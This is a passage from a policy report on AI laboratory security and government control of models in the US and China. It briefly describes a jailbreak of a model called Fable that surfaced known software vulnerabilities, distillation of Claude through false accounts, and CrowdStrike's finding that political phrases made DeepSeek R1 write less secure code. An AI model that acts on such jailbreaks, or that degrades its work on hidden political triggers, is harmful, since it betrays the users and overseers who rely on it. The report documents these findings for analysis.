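| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

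The RAND team listed 38 ways to attack a laboratory, from bribery to exploiting hardware flaws, and judged which attackers could carry out each one. To reach a given security level, a laboratory has to defend against all of them, because an attacker needs only one. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, runs Irregular, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject.

In December 2026 the two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, were at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with their security. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays this from a Financial Times report. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said this was well below what they would need to defend against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser,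 thought the companies should be required to do more.

Anthropic disputes the assessments because RAND made them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact score, but it matters little for the contest with China. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. It also said that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them.

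The American government has mostly offered AI developers help with security. The White House's AI Action Plan told defence and intelligence agencies to work with developers to guard against hackers and insiders, but it did not set a minimum level of security that developers had to meet.

AI may be making existing defences less effective. The budgets in RAND's table date from 2024, two years before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. An attacker with a similar model might do for $1 million what used to cost $10 million, in which case a laboratory would have to improve its defences to stay at level 3.

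### Defences

The simplest defence for weights is to keep fewer copies in fewer places. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentioned that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights. Laboratories can also encrypt the weights, require a second person to approve any transfer, and let most staff use the model without being able to copy it.

The size of the file also helps the defender. A data centre that writes a million tokens a second sends out only about four megabytes of text a second. If its outgoing connection were limited to that rate, the 1.4-terabyte file would take four days to leave, even if the thief used the whole connection and cut off every customer. A thief who used only 1% of the connection to avoid attention would need more than a year, and the model would be out of date by then. The limit works only if the laboratory has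 no faster connection, which is inconvenient for researchers who move models between sites. It also doesn't prevent someone from carrying the file out on a disk.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write requirements for security level 5, tries to limit how much the required measures reduce productivity. Lost productivity explains much of the laboratories' slow progress on security, especially since a company that accepts the loss sees no benefit if no attack comes.

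A laboratory can protect know-how by restricting each project to the people who need access, but researchers then lose ideas they would have got from colleagues. Better use of existing records would disrupt research less. At Google, nobody compared the records that placed Ding's laptop in China with those that showed his badge opening doors in California at the same time.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

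Nobody has publicly shown that China, or any other state, has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The known incidents are smaller. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's older models. The New York Times reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.

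This record is weak evidence of safety, because a capable intelligence agency would try to leave no trace and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet. Stories of stolen weights, such as the one in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, are still conjecture.

The distillation campaigns are better evidence. Alibaba would have had little reason to collect Claude's answers through false accounts if it had had Claude's weights, so the main Chinese laboratories probably did not have them, at least in mid-2026. A Chinese agency might have stolen weights without sharing them, but then the theft did little for China's commercial models.

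### Researchers and suspicion

American AI depends on Chinese-born researchers, though Ding's case encourages some people to treat them as a risk. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, including universities, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, the Carnegie Endowment found 87 still there in 2025.

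The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage linked to China, and ended it in 2022 after complaints that it had swept up innocent people. In late 2021, MIT Technology Review found 77 cases under the initiative, only 19 of which included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Many of the others concerned academics who had failed to disclose Chinese funding. Of the 148 people charged, 130 were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, where US authorities could not arrest them.

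The initiative did catch spies, including Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was sentenced to 20 years for trying to steal aircraft-engine technology. But a judge acquitted the engineering professor Anming Hu, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA (Times Higher Education, *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*). The chipmaker that prosecutors accused of stealing designs from the American company Micron also won an acquittal, Saunders reported in the *Daily Journal*. In an older espionage case, against the state-owned Pangang Group, the Justice Department dropped the charges mid-trial, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

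Law360's *USA v. Ding* quotes Chhabria in April 2025 as saying that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case against Ding if it had involved another country. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, and he let the theft convictions stand.

Tighter screening would mostly flag innocent people, because thieves are rare. Suppose three of a laboratory's 3,000 employees would steal from it, and a screening programme catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag two or three thieves and about 150 honest employees. Screening only people born in China would reduce false alarms, but it would miss anyone like Williams, who came from one of America's closest allies.

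Suspicion also drives people away. In a survey that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 61% of scientists of Chinese descent at American universities had thought about leaving the country. A researcher who moves to Beijing can legally take years of experience with them. China's government seems to value such expertise, since it limits foreign travel by some of its own AI researchers. Checks for behaviour such as unusual copying or an undisclosed second job can apply to every employee, and they would have exposed Ding much earlier.

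## How Washington directs American laboratories

Washington has mostly left the laboratories to guard their own secrets, but in 2026 it began to intervene in who could use their models and for what. The government owns no frontier laboratory, and no statute gives it general power to approve or forbid a model's release. It has instead used its purchasing, export controls that Congress wrote for other goods, and private requests. Laboratories can refuse to sell to the government, but they have little choice about complying with export controls.

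### Political neutrality in federal contracts

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that agencies buy. A model has to answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Its developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

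The order requires less than its title suggests. A vendor can comply by disclosing its model's standing instructions, specifications and test results, and agencies can make exceptions for national-security systems. But the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example of a dogma that distorts AI, so a nervous vendor can guess which answers will bring complaints. Developers also tend to sell much the same model to everyone, so changes made to win a federal contract may extend the administration's idea of neutrality to users who never deal with the government. A developer that objects can still give up federal sales.

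### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers permit all lawful uses. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on the department's classified systems, refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. Agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.

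The Pentagon is right to care about reliability in the ordinary military sense, since a commander can't stop during an operation to negotiate with a supplier. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, and the Pentagon promptly did so. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems at about the same time, and said it had kept similar limits while accepting lawful use as the standard.

The government then did more than change suppliers. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon announced that it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it formally did in March. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* traces the designation to Anthropic's refusal over weapons and surveillance. Congress created the label to protect military systems from suppliers that an adversary could use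 for spying or sabotage. The label stops defence contractors from using the supplier's products in their Pentagon work. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. The threat and the designation are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is indispensable to national defence and the other that it is too dangerous for contractors to use.

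Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked Trump's ban and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, while other agencies could go back to using it. The administration was still fighting for the designation in August, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank.

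Anthropic's terms would let it set limits on how the military uses Claude, while the Pentagon's would leave the law as the only limit, interpreted by the government's own lawyers, often in secret. A presidential memorandum of 5 June leans toward the Pentagon's position. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump told the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "steerable, and controllable".

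### A voluntary framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed the government. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies test models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

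A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials help choose those partners. The aim is to let operators of banks, hospitals and power grids find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have similar tools.

All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order says it is not intended to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

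### The letter of 12 June

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to let any foreign national use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a closely related model that it had just put on general sale. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to separate Americans from everyone else at that scale, so it shut off both models for all customers.

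Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. This revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to have it recalled.

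Officials did little to show that Anthropic was wrong, though the company had a strong incentive to play the problem down. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had assessed the risks itself, and that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision and said that none had to.

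#### Did Anthropic export anything?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, the kind that Nvidia says it never received about Megaspeed. BIS sends these notices fairly regularly to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

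Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis weak. Lutnick relied partly on a military-intelligence regulation that applies to users from certain countries, including China and Russia. He applied it to citizens of Britain and Japan as well, and did not identify any military-intelligence use. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as an export. Under American law, an engineer in California who gives controlled source code to a Chinese colleague has exported it to China. But this "deemed export" requires a release of the technology itself, and someone who uses Fable receives answers without seeing the weights or the code.

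Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has often warned. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with the example of compiled software, the machine-readable form in which companies sell most programs. The regulations exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why distillation should count if that laborious extraction doesn't.

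The department's position was more awkward because BIS still held that renting out computing power was not an export. In June 2026 a Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of advanced chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Canadian could not use Fable even for a simple task such as editing a letter.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which makes a ruling less likely.

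#### How the controls ended

The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised. It also added safeguards that pass some hacking questions to an older, weaker Claude model. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

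During the shutdown, the government decided only who could use Fable. Afterwards it also had some influence over what Fable would do for its users. Most customers presumably want a model that refuses to help hackers, but security researchers ask many of the same questions hackers do, and neither the researchers nor Anthropic chose the new limits on what Fable would answer.

### Licensing without a licence

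On the day Commerce eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned to offer the model to everyone, and Sam Altman announced the change as "bad news". The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

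Adam Conner, who wrote the American Progress article, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step does. The administration now decides which standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. People with quite different politics have reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls an earlier prediction that the voluntary programme would turn into involuntary preapproval, and says events have confirmed it.

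Lutnick did not breach the June order. The disclaimer in section 3(c) applies only to the section that sets up the framework, and section 5 preserves departments' existing legal powers. The disclaimer also gave up very little because, as Just Security points out, Trump had no statute that would have let him lawfully create a licensing system by order.

The threat of restrictions matters more to a developer than the wording of the policy. When a congressman asked what would make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A laboratory that skips the review risks losing its product after launch, when customers already depend on it, so most would prefer to wait 30 days. In practice, the review is close to licensing, except that an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the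 criteria and appeal against a refusal.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, so nobody outside the process can read it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what was still unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The administration may have intervened more often than the public cases suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime".

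A delay of this kind reduces American capability less than its length suggests. Thirty days is between an eighth and a third of the American lead, but the wait postpones sales, and the laboratory's researchers can keep using the model and building the next one. The original letter was worse for capability because it locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, and many of the industry's best researchers come from abroad.

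The framework also applies only to developers that cooperate. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, and quoted a lobbyist who said it was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Early access therefore gives American banks and utilities a head start only until Chinese developers catch up and release their own models.

### The NSA and code-breaking research

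Encryption protects banking and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. According to VandeHei, since the summer of 2026 at least Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on this mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough compute.

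VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The New York Times had reported a few days earlier that the request came from the NSA, but the agency disputes this. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing the accounts of a pause.

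In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses in some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The statement did not confirm a request or announce a pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are not affected. Both companies have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

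The fear of theft is reasonable. A method for breaking encryption stays valuable after a model is out of date, and reviewers have judged the two companies' security inadequate against a determined state. A laboratory can avoid this risk by not developing the method.

The companies countered with cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, which is already a great acceleration, and many hospitals and governments will be slower. A long pause could leave defenders knowing less than attackers. There is a better case for continuing the research in a few well-guarded places and speeding up everyone else's move to the new standards.

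The NSA has mixed interests here because it also breaks other countries' codes and benefits from weaknesses that nobody else knows about. It nevertheless advised the public on 2 December to switch to post-quantum encryption immediately, which will gradually make the weaknesses worthless to its own code-breakers. On this evidence, the agency put protecting American systems first. Its aims were mostly the same as the laboratories'. The arrangement is most likely to hurt outside cryptographers, because commercial models may refuse to help them test a code.

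### Should the state direct the laboratories?

The encryption case is the best argument for some state direction. The government knows things about foreign spies and its own networks that it can't tell a private company, and VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the top models properly. The government can also warn every bank and hospital at once. But it can keep the details of an attack secret and still publish which models need a review, how long the review lasts and how a company can appeal, because those rules wouldn't help an attacker.

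Secret reviews also create a security problem. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities. For example, a Chinese agency that could not break into Anthropic's systems might try the government's instead.

Supporters of state direction also argue from democracy: decisions about war or mass surveillance should belong to people whom voters can remove, such as a president, rather than to the head of a laboratory. This argument is strong in principle, but it requires voters and Congress to know what the government has decided. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy in private letters to single companies. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were a second check on uses that the public would probably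 never hear about. That check was weak, since a company can drop its limits whenever it likes, but the supply-chain designation punished Anthropic for setting any limits at all.

Power without published rules is easy to abuse. *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), from the libertarian R Street Institute, quotes the institute's Adam Thierer as saying that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". The timing supports the suspicion, since the export controls came less than four months after the quarrel with the Pentagon. The limits on GPT-5.6 count against it, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and still had to wait.

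Conner also worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. He imagines officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but if it did, developers could no longer avoid the neutrality rules by declining a contract.

Most of the critics would leave the state some power. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order had the right structure but should have made it mandatory. Conner would add compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule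 the president. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, would prefer to rely on the testing agreements that laboratories already have with CAISI, because the next administration will inherit any regulatory choke point. Relying on those agreements would have been reasonable before June, but it does nothing to limit the export-control power that Commerce has since claimed.

Foreign users have the least protection. For 19 days they lost access to the most capable model they could buy, because of a letter that did not distinguish between Chinese military officers and Danish hospitals. Customers who had downloaded an open Chinese model did not face this risk. Allied governments also have reason to worry. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished framework would prevent American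 laboratories from sharing models with other governments in this way.

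## How Beijing directs Chinese laboratories and their models

Beijing has had a formal system for controlling model releases since 2023, whereas Washington improvised its control over them in 2026. Chinese developers can read most of Beijing's criteria in advance.

The system is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued in July 2023. A company must file its model with the administration before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret that condition broadly, so it covers general chatbots. The company tests the model itself or pays a contractor to test it, then submits the results with details of the model's training data and filters. Officials may then test the model with their own questions. More than 600 services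 had completed the process by November 2025.

The measures exempt research and services that people in mainland China can't use. A laboratory can therefore train a model and use it internally, even to build the next one, without filing anything. Publishing weights on a foreign website may not count as a service in China either. Registration, like the American 30-day review, gives officials leverage mainly when a company wants to sell.

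### State money and Party cells

Most leading Chinese laboratories are private, but several have taken state money. In March 2025 investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Z.ai, then called Zhipu. Even a small stake can bring influence. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

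The state is also a large customer. After DeepSeek released R1, local governments hurried to install it, and the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "AI employees" to handle paperwork. A laboratory that depends on such contracts has an incentive to anticipate what officials want. Officials also press companies to buy Chinese chips.

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party cell wherever three or more members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate it. In a private firm, the cell has no formal vote on business decisions. Outsiders know very little about whether these cells affect which models a laboratory builds, so the existence of a cell is weak evidence that the Party controls the laboratory day to day.

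### Meta's purchase of Manus

The best-documented case of direct intervention is that of Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks such as market research. Manus runs on other developers' models, so a buyer would get its engineering, customers and team, but no frontier model.

Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company founded in 2022, developed the early version of Manus. The founders set up a Singapore company in 2023, launched Manus in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. That summer they moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, records that Manus had 105 employees and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue by December. On 29 December, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The press estimated the price at between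 $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

China's commerce ministry announced in January that it would check Meta's purchase of Manus against the laws on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, although Manus was formally a Singaporean company. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore. In March, Beijing barred Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

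In a one-sentence announcement on 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission said its investment-review office had prohibited foreign investment in what Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translated as "the Manus acquisition project" and had ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The commission gave no reasons and did not name Meta. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the order was the first time China had used its 2021 rules on foreign investment to undo a deal that had already closed.

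#### The legal ground

Those rules let the government review investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly" if the investor gains control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies. Control can mean much less than a majority of the shares. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that material influence over a company's personnel, finances or technology is enough. A full review can take 105 working days and end in approval, approval with conditions, or prohibition.

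It was hard for officials to show that Meta had invested in China at all. Chambers thinks the word "project" solved this problem. It let them treat the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous process, through which an American company acquired a Chinese product and the people who made it. That description is reasonable, since the product and team had hardly changed along the way. But it sets no clear limit, so a founder can't tell how many years abroad, or how many foreign engineers, would make a Chinese start-up foreign.

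The laws the commerce ministry originally listed would have been harder to use than a security review. O'Melveny points out that export controls and data rules give officials no power to reverse a change of ownership, and that competition law would have required evidence of harm and a published explanation. The export-control case also looks weak. Chambers notes that the AI entry in China's catalogue of restricted technologies covers speech recognition and AI interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Nobody has shown that Manus's technology falls under that entry. A security review did not require such proof, and its outcome is final under Chinese law, so Meta could not appeal.

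Zhou believes Beijing worried about losing technology, data and skilled people to an American rival, and about the precedent of a company escaping its rules by moving to Singapore. The commission gave no reasons, so this is a plausible inference. Chambers makes a similar guess and adds that officials probably tried to negotiate with the parties first, because the rules provide for consultation and conditional approval. No public record confirms such negotiations.

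Beijing had leverage over Manus because the company's two founders were in China, though it could not have seized the offices in Singapore. It also had some leverage over Meta, which earns about a tenth of its revenue from Chinese advertisers seeking customers abroad.

#### How it ended

Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August Manus announced it would delete data that some users had created since the day of the sale. A person close to the company told Caixin that Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, all earlier investors, had bought the shares back from Meta for $2 billion (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). By early September Manus was running independently under its founders.

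On 8 October, Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Excluding the new money, the company was valued at about $3.5 billion, 75% more than Meta had paid. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that the new money came mainly from the Chinese fund Boyu Capital and from IDG, that Beijing had lifted the travel bans on both founders, and that ownership was now mostly Chinese. Manus kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing.

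A source close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that everyone had won. That is roughly true of the investors, who had collected Meta's money in December and bought the company back before its value rose. Meta got its money back but lost the product. Its engineers still have what they learned in several months of working with Manus, despite the order, and Chambers doubts that anyone can fully undo a merger of AI businesses.

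Other founders now have less reason to start in China and move later, and one who expects to want an American buyer might sensibly leave before writing any code. Beijing has also closed some of the legal routes. Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* explains that rules in effect since 1 July tie such deals to export-control and data-security law. The Jerusalem Post noted that the rules don't specify which deals officials will block. The securities regulator has also become stricter about the offshore holding companies that Chinese firms use to list abroad (Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026)).

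### Who may leave the country

Since early 2026 some of the top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to go abroad. China had long applied such limits to managers of state companies and to scientists in sensitive fields. In September, officials began telling some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relays this from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Bloomberg adds that the policy is not a blanket ban and that it was unclear how many families it affected.

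Article 4 of the State Council's new exit and entry rules, which became law on 15 September, gives the commerce ministry and other departments a separate power to stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules and "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Bans for crimes committed abroad last from six months to three years, but technology bans have no fixed limit, according to DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation*. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how far the power reaches only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese consultancy, had found no reported use of the power by 6 November.

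The new rule cannot be the basis for the travel approvals, though many reports treat the two as one policy. The lawyers Song and Guan stress that Article 4 applies only to someone who has committed a violation, and that a person's occupation or employer is not enough. DeepSeek's engineers seem to be on the approval list because of their occupation and employer. The approvals also began months before the rule took effect, as did the ban on Manus's founders. Officials must be relying on older laws or on instructions to employers, which an engineer would find hard to challenge.

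The travel limits probably keep some know-how in China, because an engineer who never visits California is harder to recruit. They may also backfire, because a student who expects to lose the freedom to leave China after joining DeepSeek has a reason not to join. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report, suggests that ambitious researchers may have to choose early in their careers between staying for good and leaving.

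### "Core socialist values"

The 2023 measures also govern what models may produce. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of 12 that includes patriotism, democracy and the rule of law. The article's prohibitions matter more in practice. Models must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the country's image. The article also bans material that most governments would object to, such as the promotion of terrorism.

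Such phrases are hard to test, so a national standards committee, TC260, converted them into pass marks. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks, eight of them under core socialist values. A developer has to write its own question banks and then draw samples from them:

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
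|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

As the last row shows, the questions a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything political. The model has to give acceptable answers, which pushes developers towards the official account.

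These requirements affect a model at several stages. Before training, the developer samples each source of text and must drop it if more than 5% is illegal or harmful, so some subjects become rare in the training data. Later, the developer trains the model on examples of approved answers, such as those that DeepSeek had Claude write about dissidents. Finally, a filter outside the model checks conversations against a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which is why users of DeepSeek's website have seen an answer appear and then vanish. The filter is not included when someone downloads the weights, but the effects of training remain.

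Further training can change what a model learned in earlier training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained with about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that the new version answered questions on those topics freely and reasoned as well as the original.

### Testing models for political content

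In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI ran the downloaded weights of three DeepSeek models, so the website's filter did not affect the results. It compared them with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives. CAISI is part of the American government, so one of the two competitors decided which narratives were misleading. The ratio also doesn't show how often DeepSeek's models repeated these narratives, which may still be rare. The result does show that some of the slant is in the weights, but not how it got there. A model trained on a censored Chinese internet might pick up the same narratives even if its developer did nothing to instill them.

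In its later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model was censored about as heavily as DeepSeek in Chinese, but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. This pattern would be odd if the model were meant to persuade foreigners. It is consistent with Moonshot wanting to satisfy its domestic regulator and not caring much what the model said in other languages, though the Chinese training text could also explain it.

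In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tried to separate the effect of censored training data from that of developers' own choices. They put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while GPT and Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models were also more evasive than the American ones in English, where censored Chinese text should matter less, so Pan and Xu put more weight on the developers' choices. Their evidence for deliberate censorship is better than CAISI's, and given the pass marks, the developers very probably did it on purpose. None of these tests measures whether anyone intends the effect on foreign users.

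#### Insecure code for Tibet

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that political words could make DeepSeek's R1 write less secure code. Its researchers added phrases to 50 programming tasks that had no bearing on the work, such as who the customer was or where it was based. They ran each task five times in each of 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 requests. R1's programs had serious flaws 19% of the time without any added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

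The Tibet figure on its own is weaker than it sounds. Each version had only 250 attempts, so luck could easily move its rate by two or three percentage points, and the most striking of 120 comparisons will look impressive even if the phrases have no effect. Luck can't explain CrowdStrike's finding about Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of those requests, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. The researchers ran the raw weights, so the refusals came from the model.

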